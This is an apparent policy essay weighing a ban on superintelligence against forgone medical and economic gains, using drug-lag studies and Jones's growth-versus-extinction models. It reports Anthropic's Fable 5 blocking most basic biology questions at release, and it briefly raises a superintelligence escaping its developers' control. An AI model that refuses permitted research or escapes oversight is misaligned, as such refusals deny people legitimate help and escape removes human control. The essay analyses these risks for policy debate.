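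The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the Japanese company Takeda acquired from Nimbus Therapeutics. In two phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on a placebo. In a direct comparison with Sotyktu, an existing drug of the same type, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at week 16, compared with 14% on Sotyktu, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is expected to decide in mid-March 2027.

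Zasocitinib clearly works, but whether AI discovered it is debatable. Nimbus combined machine learning with physics-based simulations to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and the drug's target was already known. Nimbus's head of research has said that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use". The drug treats psoriasis, which kills few people, so it will do little to reduce the 170,000 deaths a day.

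As of November 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug discovered by AI. Some candidates have failed, including Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS, which did not get beyond an early trial. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) found that AI-developed drugs tend to do better than others in phase 1, but that the advantage may not last in later phases. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, and a molecule can be safe without treating the disease.

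These results are weak evidence about superintelligence in either direction. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, and drugs now in phase 3 generally began with the AI available several years ago. Any drugs that the much stronger models of 2026 help design may not reach patients until the 2030s.

### Why mathematics has moved faster

In 2026, general-purpose AI models solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. This is strong evidence that such models can make discoveries that had eluded the best human experts for decades, and critics of a ban can reasonably ask why medicine would be different.

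Pierson answers that AI does best where it can generate unlimited data, experiment freely and see exactly what happened, as in chess, mathematics and programming. Computers can check a formal proof but cannot yet establish that a drug is safe in people. For a similar reason, Kelsey Piper, a journalist who otherwise expects AI to transform the world, is doubtful that it will cure cancer. According to Demsas, who debated her, Piper thinks language models are good at tasks with verifiable answers, but curing cancer involves many tasks without them.

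The mathematical results make superhuman discovery more plausible, but they are weak evidence of how quickly a discovery would reach patients. They might matter for medicine if a superintelligence could predict a drug's effects so reliably that regulators would accept smaller trials. Developers would first need to run trials to show that the predictions were reliable.

### Skeptics about the promised cures

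*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft book chapter, goes further than Pierson and questions whether superintelligence would be useful at all. The chapter starts from the claim that intelligence is not a single scale. Bats, chimpanzees and caterpillars are each good at different things, and more of one ability is not always an advantage. A system with every ability at its maximum might solve any solvable problem, but nobody knows how to build one, and it might need so much computing power and time that its answers came too late. A useful system would have to be more limited and suited to human problems. The chapter criticizes enthusiasts for rarely explaining how being better at "scientific creativity" would end poverty or climate change.

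The complaint about missing explanations is fair. Someone who claims that superintelligence would prevent most deaths should be able to say which step it would speed up, and by how much. The chapter's doubts about feasibility are less convincing now, because they rely on the limitations of models from 2024 and earlier. They are also of limited help to supporters of a ban, because if superintelligence is a long way off, a ban prevents little, even though it also gives up little in the near term.

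Emilia Javorsky, a physician at FLI who lost her father to cancer, similarly argues in the podcast mentioned above that AI companies are using a false promise about medicine to justify a dangerous race. In *F Cancer*, Marcus agrees with much of an essay she wrote on the subject, especially its objection to the idea that technology alone can solve such problems. FLI campaigns for a prohibition, so Javorsky is not neutral, but clinical evidence can eventually settle her claim.

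Pierson has more at stake than most people in this debate because she carries a mutation that greatly increases her risk of breast and ovarian cancer. At 35, she has just had her ovaries removed, and her risk of breast cancer will reach one in four by age 40. Amodei, her former mentor, was doing cancer research when she met him 15 years ago. Even so, she hopes superhuman AI will be delayed. She would accept a longer wait for medical advances if it gave society more time to deal with AI's effects on work, inequality, surveillance and war, according to AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026).

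Her essay shows that a person can have a lot to gain from faster progress and still prefer caution. She says she doesn't expect a cure soon, so the essay doesn't show what she would choose if she expected one within five years. She argues for slower development, not a permanent ban. Other patients may feel differently, and Yudkowsky says that, as far as he knows, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they would put their families in danger for the chance of a cure.

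### Could narrow tools be enough?

Most supporters of a ban would keep narrow medical AI legal and argue that it could provide much of the gain. Hardin quotes several signatories of the FLI statement who say superintelligence is unnecessary. Yudkowsky and Soares point to gene therapy, cancer vaccines and other research that would continue under a ban.

The record so far gives this reply some support:

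| Advance | Kind of AI | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Narrow: predicts the shapes of proteins | A Nobel Prize, but no revolution in drug development |
| Breast cancer screening | Narrow: reads mammograms | 12% fewer cancers found between screenings |
| Rentosertib | Narrow: selects targets and designs molecules | Promising small trial, phase 3 under way |
| Zasocitinib | Narrow: machine learning with physical simulation | Succeeded in phase 3, FDA decision due |
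| Data analysis and trial paperwork | General: language models | Researchers and companies report saving time |
| Proofs of open problems | General: language models | Several famous problems solved |

The screening result comes from MASAI, a randomized trial of more than 100,000 women in Sweden. Cancers that appear between screenings are rare, so even in a trial of that size a 12% difference could be due to chance. But the trial did show that radiologists using AI missed no more cancers than usual while doing much less work.

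So narrow tools account for nearly all the medical results that researchers have tested in patients. This is partly because general models have only recently become good enough to do serious scientific work, and trials of anything they discover would barely have begun. General models also help with parts of research that a protein model can't do. Pierson's students used to write code to analyze medical data and now describe what they want in plain English, and one of them recently made a medical discovery with AI's help. Novo Nordisk, a Danish drug company, uses Anthropic's Claude to reduce the paperwork for clinical trials. Such savings could be substantial, since research laboratories spend about 40% of their effort on operations rather than science.

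Pierson also argues that scientists have not fully used the AI they already have. If so, medicine could keep improving for years with existing models. This supports a pause more than a permanent ban, because the unused potential of those models will eventually run out.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest preserving the brains of people who die, so that future medicine can revive them. If this worked, far fewer lives would be lost to delay. But nobody has revived a preserved human brain, and very few people have signed up for the procedure. A permanent ban would also rule out the sort of AI that Yudkowsky and Soares expect could both offer immortality and restore a preserved person, so revival would depend on ordinary science eventually finding a way.

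### Which systems would the Act allow?

The reply also assumes that the useful systems would stay legal. Most narrow medical tools would stay legal under the Sanders–Casar bill, because they cannot match humans across many domains and need much less computing power than the 10^25 operations at which the bill's pause begins. ESM3, a large protein model released in 2024, took just over 10^24 operations, about a tenth of the bill's threshold. But that is slightly over the limit in MIRI's proposed agreement, so a successor might need an exception from the agreement's inspectors.

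Scientists' access to general models is less secure. The pause applies to development, so they could presumably keep using models that companies had already released. They might have to wait a year or two for better ones, or much longer if Congress were slow to fund the new department.

The permanent ban could also apply to some existing models. OpenAI released a model called Astra on September 3, 2026, the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill. Axios reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he is right, Astra might have been illegal under the bill's original definition, which included systems that only match humans. Under the summary Sanders and Casar released that day, the new agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The later, narrower wording may not cover Astra but could well cover its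 successors, the general models most likely to speed up science.

A narrow tool isn't necessarily safe either. A model that is very good at designing proteins could help someone design a toxin, and the bill's list of precursor characteristics includes the ability to help design biological weapons. General models raise the same problem. The Atlantic reports that when Anthropic released its general model Fable 5 in 2026, the company feared misuse for bioweapons and at first stopped the model from answering most basic biology questions, which made it less useful for cancer research than weaker models. Safety measures can therefore deprive medicine of some of AI's benefits even without a ban, so an analyst shouldn't attribute all of these losses to the ban.

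### How economists have counted deaths from delay

Economists have been estimating the losses from delayed medicines for more than 50 years. The debate began with a 1962 US law that required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Congress passed the law after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in other countries.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Sam Peltzman (1973) fitted a statistical model to the years before 1962 to predict how many new drugs would have appeared afterward without that year's drug amendments. The model predicted little change, but the actual number fell from about 40 a year to about 16. Peltzman then used demand data to estimate the value of the missing drugs. He concluded that patients lost more from not having them than they gained from avoiding useless ones, and that the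 net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10% on drug purchases.

Much of the later dispute was about whether the law had caused the fall. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which did not then require the same proof that drugs worked. During the 1960s, new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the causes of the British fall had the same effect in the United States, the law could account for only a twofold fall there.

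Other researchers estimated the lives lost to "drug lag", the time between a drug's approval abroad and its approval in the United States, by multiplying the lag by the number of people the drug would have saved each year. Dale Gieringer (1985) estimated that delay caused between 21,000 and 120,000 American deaths a decade, while the FDA's extra caution prevented 5,000 to 10,000. Such estimates depend heavily on which drugs are included. Some delayed drugs would have saved many people, but practolol, a heart drug that Britain approved and the United States never did, turned out to damage patients' eyes.

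A 1992 reform allowed a better test. Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and use the money to review drugs faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access saved up to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that later proved unsafe caused the loss of at most 56,000. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that drugs approved just before the FDA's new deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later, which suggests that hurrying reviews made approved drugs less safe.

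This research supports the critics' claims that delay can kill more people than it protects, and that regulators tend to overlook the victims because nobody can identify them. But drug regulation differs from superintelligence in two ways. Researchers could see how a delayed drug had performed in another country, whereas no country has a superintelligence. And doctors could stop prescribing a bad drug after it had harmed a limited number of people.

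### An illustrative estimate

A similar calculation for superintelligence needs five inputs. The values here are illustrative:

- 62 million people die each year.
- A successful superintelligence could provide treatments that would prevent 60% of these deaths.
- The chance of success is 50%.
- Narrow tools and ordinary research could not provide 50% of the benefit in the same period.
- The ban delays the treatments by 10 years.

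Multiplying the inputs gives 62 million × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 10, or 93 million deaths, about 1.1% of the 8.3 billion people alive today. If every death counts equally and nothing else counts, the ban breaks even when it lowers the probability of extinction by 1.1 percentage points. The next table changes one input at a time and gives the break-even reduction in brackets.

| Input | Lower value | Deaths from delay | Higher value | Deaths from delay |
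|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year | 55 million | 83 million (1.0 points) | 70 million | 105 million (1.3 points) |
| Share preventable | 30% | 47 million (0.6) | 90% | 140 million (1.7) |
| Chance of success | 20% | 37 million (0.4) | 90% | 167 million (2.0) |
| Share beyond other means | 10% | 19 million (0.2) | 90% | 167 million (2.0) |
| Delay | 2 years | 19 million (0.2) | 50 years | 465 million (5.6) |

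The delay leads to about 660,000 deaths if every input is at its lower value and about 2.6 billion if every input is at its higher value. In the higher case, the ban would have to lower the probability of extinction by 31 percentage points to offset those deaths. The uncertainty is much greater than in the drug-lag studies, where Gieringer's highest estimate was about six times his lowest.

The estimate depends most on the length of the delay, which is how much later treatments arrive, not how long the law is in force. Under a permanent ban, the delay is ten years if ordinary research would produce the same treatments ten years after a superintelligence would have, and it is endless for a treatment that only superintelligence could find. Narrow tools would also achieve more in 50 years than in ten, so it is fairly pessimistic about human science to assume both a 50-year delay and a high share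 of gains that other means could not achieve.

The 50% chance of success makes sense in this estimate only if failure mostly means a superintelligence that people survive but that doesn't deliver the treatments. If the other half of launches would kill everyone, a ban that prevents a launch lowers the probability of extinction by 50 points, and a loss equivalent to 1.1 points is trivial in comparison. If extinction is the only way to fail, and its probability is *p*, launching on average saves 186 million × (1 − *p*) people from disease and kills 8.3 billion × *p*. The two are equal when *p* is about 2.2%.

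Counting deaths also treats an 85-year-old who dies of heart disease the same as a child who dies in a catastrophe. Curing one disease in a very old person may add only a few years of life, whereas extinction would take several decades from the average person alive today. This makes the estimate too favorable to an early launch, unless superintelligence would also slow aging and give old people decades more. Bostrom calculates in years of life for this reason. But the estimate also understates the gains, because it leaves out illness that doesn't kill and all scientific gains outside medicine, such as the advances in materials and climate research that ITIF expects from AI.

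Someone who thinks a launch has a 0.5% chance of causing extinction would find the medical case against a ban persuasive even at the starting values. Someone who puts the chance at 10% would find it persuasive only with something like a 50-year delay and 90% of the benefit unattainable by other means. Together, those assumptions give 837 million deaths, or 10.1 points.

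## Weighing economic growth against extinction risk

A successful superintelligence might make people much richer as well as healthier, and a permanent ban would prevent those gains. An analyst can compare deaths from delay with deaths from extinction one for one, but weighing income against extinction requires deciding how much risk of death a richer life is worth. Economists have standard tools for this, and Charles Jones of Stanford University has applied them to AI.

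### How much growth is at stake

Most economists expect AI to raise growth only slightly. For the Forecasting Research Institute's working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, researchers surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 experts on AI industry and policy, 38 forecasters with very good records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and US growth of 2.5% a year, compared with the usual baseline forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

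The researchers also asked the experts about a rapid-progress scenario, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. This scenario is closer to what a ban would prevent. Even then, they forecast growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, according to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026).

Other forecasts are far higher. In a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson tentatively gave a 30% probability to growth above 30% a year, lasting at least a decade, before 2100. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi et al., 2026) attributes the gap mainly to whether forecasters expect AGI, which AI researchers tend to do and most economists do not. The high forecasts assume that AGI will improve itself, generate new ideas quickly and replace human labor. The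 low ones assume that slow adoption and limited demand will hold back the gains, and they consider only models about as capable as GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

But the 3.5% forecast suggests that forecasters disagree about more than AGI. Those experts imagined very capable AI and still did not expect explosive growth. To predict explosive growth, a forecaster also has to assume that nothing slow, such as construction, regulation or human habit, remains essential to production.

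The difference is enormous once growth compounds:

| Yearly growth | Where the figure comes from | Size of the economy after 25 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | Medium-run baseline | 1.6 |
| 2.5% | Median survey forecast | 1.9 |
| 3.5% | Survey forecast with rapid AI progress | 2.4 |
| 10% | Jones's fast-growth case | 10.8 |
| 30% | Davidson's threshold for explosive growth | 706 |

Productivity, or output per hour of work, has not grown explosively so far. In the United States it grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), but only 0.3% in manufacturing. Quarterly rates vary widely. Over the full year to that quarter, productivity rose 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, so the other three quarters must have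 averaged about 1.6%.

The longer record is slightly better. As of early 2026, productivity had grown 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year in the previous business cycle (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). The improvement matters, but AI can't explain all of it, because the current cycle began three years before ChatGPT's release. Any contribution from AI also came from systems that a ban on superintelligence would leave mostly unaffected.

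In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a reason why growth might lag behind AI capability. They regard advanced AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend on how fast people and organizations change. They give the example of clinical trials, which they think reformers should try to speed up. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first experiments, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. The forecasts of explosive growth rely on AI that can do open-ended research well. Kapoor and Narayanan had made a related case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which compares AI with electricity and the internet.

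If they are right, a ban would forgo less growth than enthusiasts expect, at least for the first few decades, and institutional reform could get more growth out of existing AI. They do not conclude that governments should stop AI, though. They criticize people who treat slowing its capabilities as the main way to stay safe, and would rather make society more resilient. But slow institutions may delay the benefits more than the danger, because a superintelligence that has escaped its developers' control may not have to wait for regulators and customers as a company does.

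### Jones's model of when to stop

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how large a risk of extinction is worth taking for faster growth. In the simpler of the two models in his working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a planner chooses the number of years, *T*, to run an advanced AI. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate *g*, and each year carries a fixed chance, *δ*, of killing everyone. The planner then switches the AI off, and if people have survived, their consumption stays constant forever. To simplify the mathematics, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive as soon as the planner chooses *T*.

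The planner picks *T* to maximize expected welfare:

e^(−δT) × N × u(c₀e^(gT)) / ρ

The first factor is the probability of survival. The other factors give the welfare of *N* people, who each get utility *u* from consumption that starts at *c₀*, with later years discounted at a rate *ρ*. Death counts as zero utility. *N* and *ρ* scale every option equally, so they don't affect the choice.

Each additional year of AI raises consumption by *g* and carries a probability *δ* of extinction. Jones compares the two using *v*, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. The planner should continue as long as *δ* × *v* is less than *g*, and so should stop when *v* reaches *g*/*δ*. For an average American, *v* is about 6, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000. If AI produces 10% growth, the planner should therefore not start if the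 yearly risk is above 1.67% (10% divided by 6).

The planner eventually stops because of diminishing marginal utility, meaning each extra dollar of consumption adds less to a person's welfare than the one before. An extra $20,000 a year matters much more to someone living on $20,000 than to someone living on $200,000. As people get richer, extra income matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so *v* rises.

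How fast it rises depends on the curvature of the utility function, *γ*. If *γ* is 1, utility is logarithmic: every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, without limit. If *γ* is 2 or more, welfare approaches a ceiling that no amount of money can exceed. With 10% growth, the results are:

| Curvature (*γ*) | Years of AI at 1% yearly risk | Consumption afterward (today = 1) | Total extinction risk accepted | Years of AI at 2% yearly risk |
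|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 54.6 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 0 |

So a planner with logarithmic utility would accept a one-in-three chance of ending humanity in return for a 55-fold rise in living standards.

With a curvature of 2 and today's consumption set to 1, utility has to be 7 − 1/*c* to match today's value of life. Utility is then 6 today and can never exceed 7, and the value of a year of life is 7*c* − 1. With 10% growth and a yearly risk of 1%, *g*/*δ* is 10, so the planner stops when 7*c* − 1 = 10, or *c* = 1.57. Reaching that level takes 4.5 years, and the chance of surviving them is 95.6%.

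Expected welfare is 0.956 × 6.36, or about 6.08, compared with 6 if the planner never uses the AI. The best use of AI is thus only 1.4% better than a permanent ban. Running it for 40 years, as the logarithmic planner would, gives 4.68, which is much worse than a ban. This is because even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better than it is today, which doesn't justify a large risk of extinction.

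The choice of curvature therefore matters a great deal. Jones says that much of the economic literature uses curvature values above 1. He also finds the implications of logarithmic utility unappealing, because it would justify any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption.

### Why longer lives change the answer

In Jones's second model, AI brings a single risk of extinction at the moment of adoption. This fits the launch of a superintelligence better than a risk that accumulates each year would. The planner either adopts the AI or never does. Without it, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100. Jones uses the model to find how high the one-off risk can be before never adopting is better.

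With a curvature of 2, welfare is 7/(0.01 + *m*) − 1/(0.01 + *m* + *g*), where *m* is the yearly death rate and 0.01 is Jones's discount rate after allowing for births. The acceptable risk is the one at which expected welfare is the same with and without AI. The third row of the table applies Jones's formula to a case he did not report.

| What AI does | Growth | Death rate | Welfare | Highest acceptable risk |
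|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no AI) | 2% | 1% | 325 | – |
| Raises growth | 10% | 1% | 342 | 4.9% |
| Halves the death rate | 2% | 0.5% | 438 | 25.8% |
| Does both | 10% | 0.5% | 458 | 29.0% |
| Makes consumption infinite at once | Infinite | 1% | 350 | 7.1% |

Halving the death rate is worth far more than infinite wealth, because extra consumption runs into the ceiling on utility and extra years of life do not. Jones writes that those extra years are also "in the same units" as extinction risk. With a death rate and a discount rate of 1% each, a person's future is worth 50 discounted years (1/0.02). Halving the death rate to 0.5% raises that to 66.7 years (1/0.015). A 75% chance of 66.7 years is as good as 50 years for certain, so longer life by itself justifies an extinction risk of about 25%. Higher consumption raises that figure only a little.

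If AI raised growth to 10% and also cut the death rate slightly, from 1% to 0.9%, the acceptable extinction risk would be 9.7%, about twice what growth alone would justify.

However, these calculations attribute the entire fall in mortality to superintelligence. If narrow AI tools and ordinary medicine could halve the death rate under a ban, welfare without superintelligence would be 438, and the acceptable risk would drop from 29% to 4.3%. If they achieved half that reduction, to a death rate of 0.75%, the acceptable risk would be 18.5%. The economic case against a ban therefore depends largely on the medical case, and especially on how much of the medical gain requires superintelligence. Jones also assumes that mortality falls as soon as the planner adopts the AI, without years of clinical trials.

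Many experts' estimates lie between 5% and 29%. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. As with Hinton's figure, the risk given a launch could be higher. At an estimate of 10%, Jones's second model favors never adopting an AI that only makes people richer, but it favors adopting one that also halves mortality.

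Like Bostrom's 97% threshold, these cut-offs apply to a choice between adopting now and never adopting. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be better while safety research is still lowering the risk.

### Paying for safety instead of stopping

In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that companies will develop advanced AI and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. US government agencies value an average life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, a person should be willing to pay 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to avoid a 1% risk of death. This is more than annual GDP per person, which is about $85,000. If the danger would come in the next 10 to 20 years, avoiding it could justify paying 5 to 10% of income every year until then.

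The right amount to spend also depends on how much spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, the risk of extinction is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Neither result gives any weight to future generations.

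Such sums seem less surprising when compared with the response to Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. They did so mostly by reducing economic activity, so the precedent applies at least as well to a pause on AI, which would also forgo output, as it does to a research budget.

The $100,000 figure also gives a rough limit on what a ban should cost. Suppose a ban eliminated a 1% risk of extinction but lowered growth from 3.5% to 2.5% a year. The average American's cumulative lost income would pass $100,000 in the 14th year, or in the 16th with a 3% discount rate. If the ban eliminated a risk of only 0.1%, the limit would be $10,000, and the loss would pass it in the fifth year. On these numbers, even a small risk justifies a pause of a few years, but a permanent ban needs a larger risk or a smaller loss of growth. The calculation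 leaves out forgone medical gains, which would raise the cost of a ban.

Safety spending preserves the economic growth from AI, so Jones's results give some support to Castro's preference for safety work alongside development. They also imply that safety spending should be far higher than most critics of a ban have proposed. In 65% of the simulations, it was best to spend at least 1% of US GDP, or nearly $300 billion a year.

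In the main case, spending leaves most of the risk in place. If money could remove only a fifth of the risk, the best policy would cost 5.9% of GDP a year and lower the risk only from 1% to 0.93%. A ban that everyone obeyed would remove all of it. The less safety research can accomplish, the more the choice is between accepting the risk and not launching superintelligence.

### Pauses, learning and speed limits

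Tom Houlden's online essay *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension* makes the first of Jones's models more realistic. It allows 2% growth when the AI is off, where Jones assumed none, and spreads the risk over the years in which the AI runs. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10% growth with AI and a yearly risk of 1%, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15, and the total accepted risk from about 31% to 14%. With a utility curvature of 2, the planner never runs the AI. A ban looks better in this version because people would keep getting richer under it.

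Houlden also tests a six-month pause, this time with 30% growth under AI. He supposes that the pause lets safety researchers lower the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raises the discounted value of the future by 3.27% in the most favorable case, but in most of the others it lowers that value by up to about 0.4% because it postpones the growth.

The pause helps only when utility has low curvature, even though a planner with high curvature is more cautious. The cautious planner intends to run the AI for just a few years anyway, so the pause would remove little risk.

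In one version of Houlden's model, the planner chooses how long to pause, and the yearly risk falls by about 10% for each year of waiting. A 5-year pause then lowers the yearly risk to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause lowers it to 0.27%. Houlden first found that pausing was worthwhile only if the risk fell quickly and either curvature or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 he reported an error in that calculation, and with the corrected code, pauses are worthwhile in more cases. He warns against taking any of the numbers literally, and notes that a pause makes AI safer only if people use it for safety research.

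In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a technology that raises productivity growth but may cause a disaster. Unlike in Jones's and Houlden's models, society learns over time whether it will cause one. Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should be gradual and speed up as evidence of safety accumulates. As Jones summarizes it, delay can be optimal when the harm is irreversible. They also find that if the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because a disaster would destroy more. Businesses adopt too quickly if they do not bear all of the harm.

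In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns by waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, add a second way to learn, which is to use the technology and observe the results. Waiting delays the benefits, while learning by doing risks irreversibly expanding a dangerous technology.

Their model has a company that decides how fast to scale up a technology, and a regulator that worries about harm to everyone else. The technology is either good or bad for society, and neither party knows which at the start. The company may know more than the regulator, but it feels less of the harm or keeps too much of the gain. The regulator sets a legal maximum at the pace it would choose itself, given the evidence so far. The company can go slower, and the maximum changes as evidence arrives.

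Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this adaptive speed limit gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the company knows and however one-sided its interests are. Among policies with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would still have good reason to follow at every later date. The same holds if waiting also gives researchers time to make the technology less harmful.

A permanent ban amounts to a speed limit of zero that no later evidence can change. In this model, it could be the best policy only if no evidence the regulator might obtain would ever justify starting. A conditional ban and the licensing system in the Sanders–Casar bill are both much closer to what Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend.

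However, the result is less reassuring for superintelligence than for most technologies, because it assumes that harm increases smoothly with scale and that the regulator can enforce its limit. If the first clear sign of danger were the catastrophe itself, learning by doing would come too late, and the regulator would have to rely on what it could learn by waiting.

### What the models assume

Jones's planner makes one choice for everyone, although people would choose differently from one another. With a curvature of 2 and 10% growth, someone who consumes half as much as the average American would accept a yearly risk of 2% for more than five years, a total risk of about 10%. The average American would not accept that yearly risk for even a day, and someone with twice the average consumption would refuse a risk of 1%. Poor people have more to gain from growth, so a ban that suits the average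 citizen of a rich country may not suit most of the world.

Leaving the decision to AI companies would not solve this problem, since they collect much of the gain while everyone shares the risk. Jones thinks the result without government intervention is almost certainly inefficient. A ban does not avoid the problem either, because it also imposes one choice on everybody.

The gains may also be very unequal. According to Marginal Revolution, experts expected that in the survey's rapid scenario the richest 10% of Americans would hold 80% of wealth by 2050, the highest share since 1939, and about 10 million fewer people would have jobs. In Jones's model, everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. If average consumption grew by 10% a year but a typical person's grew by only 5%, that person should refuse any yearly risk above 0.83%. They should therefore reject the 1% risk that was worth taking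 for 40 years under logarithmic utility.

Taxes and transfers could spread the income more evenly, and O'Neill and colleagues mention a wealth tax and a universal basic income. But they doubt that rich countries should pursue growth at all, because extra income does little for people whose needs are met and explosive growth could greatly damage the environment. The first reason is a strong form of diminishing marginal utility.

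Critics of a ban can object to the ceiling on utility, which makes the models cautious. Houlden mentions the economist Philip Trammell's point that new products may raise the ceiling. A thousand years ago, for example, even a very rich person could not buy antibiotics or a telephone. If superintelligence immediately raised the ceiling from 7 to 8 in Jones's second model and the death rate stayed at 1%, the acceptable risk would rise from 4.9% to 17%. Jones's calculations also omit other threats to humanity. Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that faster growth might help people escape these threats sooner.

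Giving future generations more weight can raise or lower the acceptable extinction risk. If AI only makes people richer, more weight on the future lowers the acceptable risk toward zero, because the gain is limited and an endless future is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk, because later generations would live longer too. In one of Jones's examples of this second case, with infinite consumption and a utility curvature of 2, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%.

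The 91% figure depends heavily on a discount rate so low that welfare with AI is nearly infinite, partly because a fixed birth rate and fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. Jones gets 50% in a simpler example where the number of births is stable and AI doubles life expectancy.

He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse, and he accepts that their view would justify more caution. The models do not settle the ethical question of how much future people matter.

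Jones describes his yearly risks of 1% and 2% as "completely made up". Under logarithmic utility, raising the risk from 1% to 2% changes the recommendation from 40 years of AI to none, so a government can't rely on the first model unless it knows the risk quite precisely. The second model doesn't require a precise estimate because it calculates a cut-off, but the government still has to judge whether the real risk is above or below it.

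Analysts shouldn't vary growth and risk independently because, as Jones points out, the AI most likely to transform living standards is also the most likely to be dangerous. In his first model, the highest yearly extinction risk at which the average American should start using AI is 5% if it brings 30% growth, but less than 0.6% if it brings 3.5%. A critic who relies on explosive growth to show what a ban would forgo should therefore use the extinction risk of a system powerful enough to produce that growth.

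## Counting the other catastrophic risks superintelligence might reduce

A ban on superintelligence would do nothing by itself about engineered pandemics, nuclear war or dangerous technologies not yet invented. Any of these might kill everyone or permanently cripple civilization, and critics argue that a ban would leave humanity to face them without its best protection. Bostrom expects the danger to grow as powerful technologies other than AI appear. He thinks a superintelligence with the right aims could counter new bioweapons, help governments avoid war, and advise them on the likely results of their biggest decisions.

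The argument that superintelligence would reduce other catastrophic risks is more convincing for pandemics than for war. Stopping a new disease is largely a technical problem of detecting it early and producing a vaccine or drug quickly. Preventing a nuclear war requires rival governments to trust a superintelligence's advice, and they may fear it more than they fear each other. In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh warns that a country with far superhuman AI could gain such an advantage that the usual balancing between states would stop working.

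### A risk taken once and a risk that never ends

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished "state risks", which come from remaining in a vulnerable condition, from "step risks", which come from making a particular change. An asteroid impact is a state risk because its probability accumulates for as long as humanity has no defense. Launching a superintelligence is a step risk; the philosopher Toby Ord later called step risks "transition risks".

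A permanent ban avoids the risk of the transition to superintelligence but leaves other extinction risks in place forever. Suppose that causes other than AI have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year. The cumulative risk is 9.5% over a century (1 − 0.999^100) and 63% over a thousand years. The chance of surviving ten thousand years is about 1 in 22,000. If the annual risk stays constant, the cumulative risk will eventually exceed any transition risk short of certain extinction. It would exceed a 20% transition risk after about 223 years.

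### Binder's rule for when to launch

In 2021, Damon Binder published a simple model of when to launch a superintelligence if the only aim is for humanity to survive. Let *h* be the background hazard and *p*(*t*) the probability of catastrophe if the launch takes place in year *t*. Binder assumes that a successful launch removes the background hazard completely. Humanity then has to survive both the wait and the launch, and the chance of surviving both is:

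e^(−ht) × (1 − p(t))

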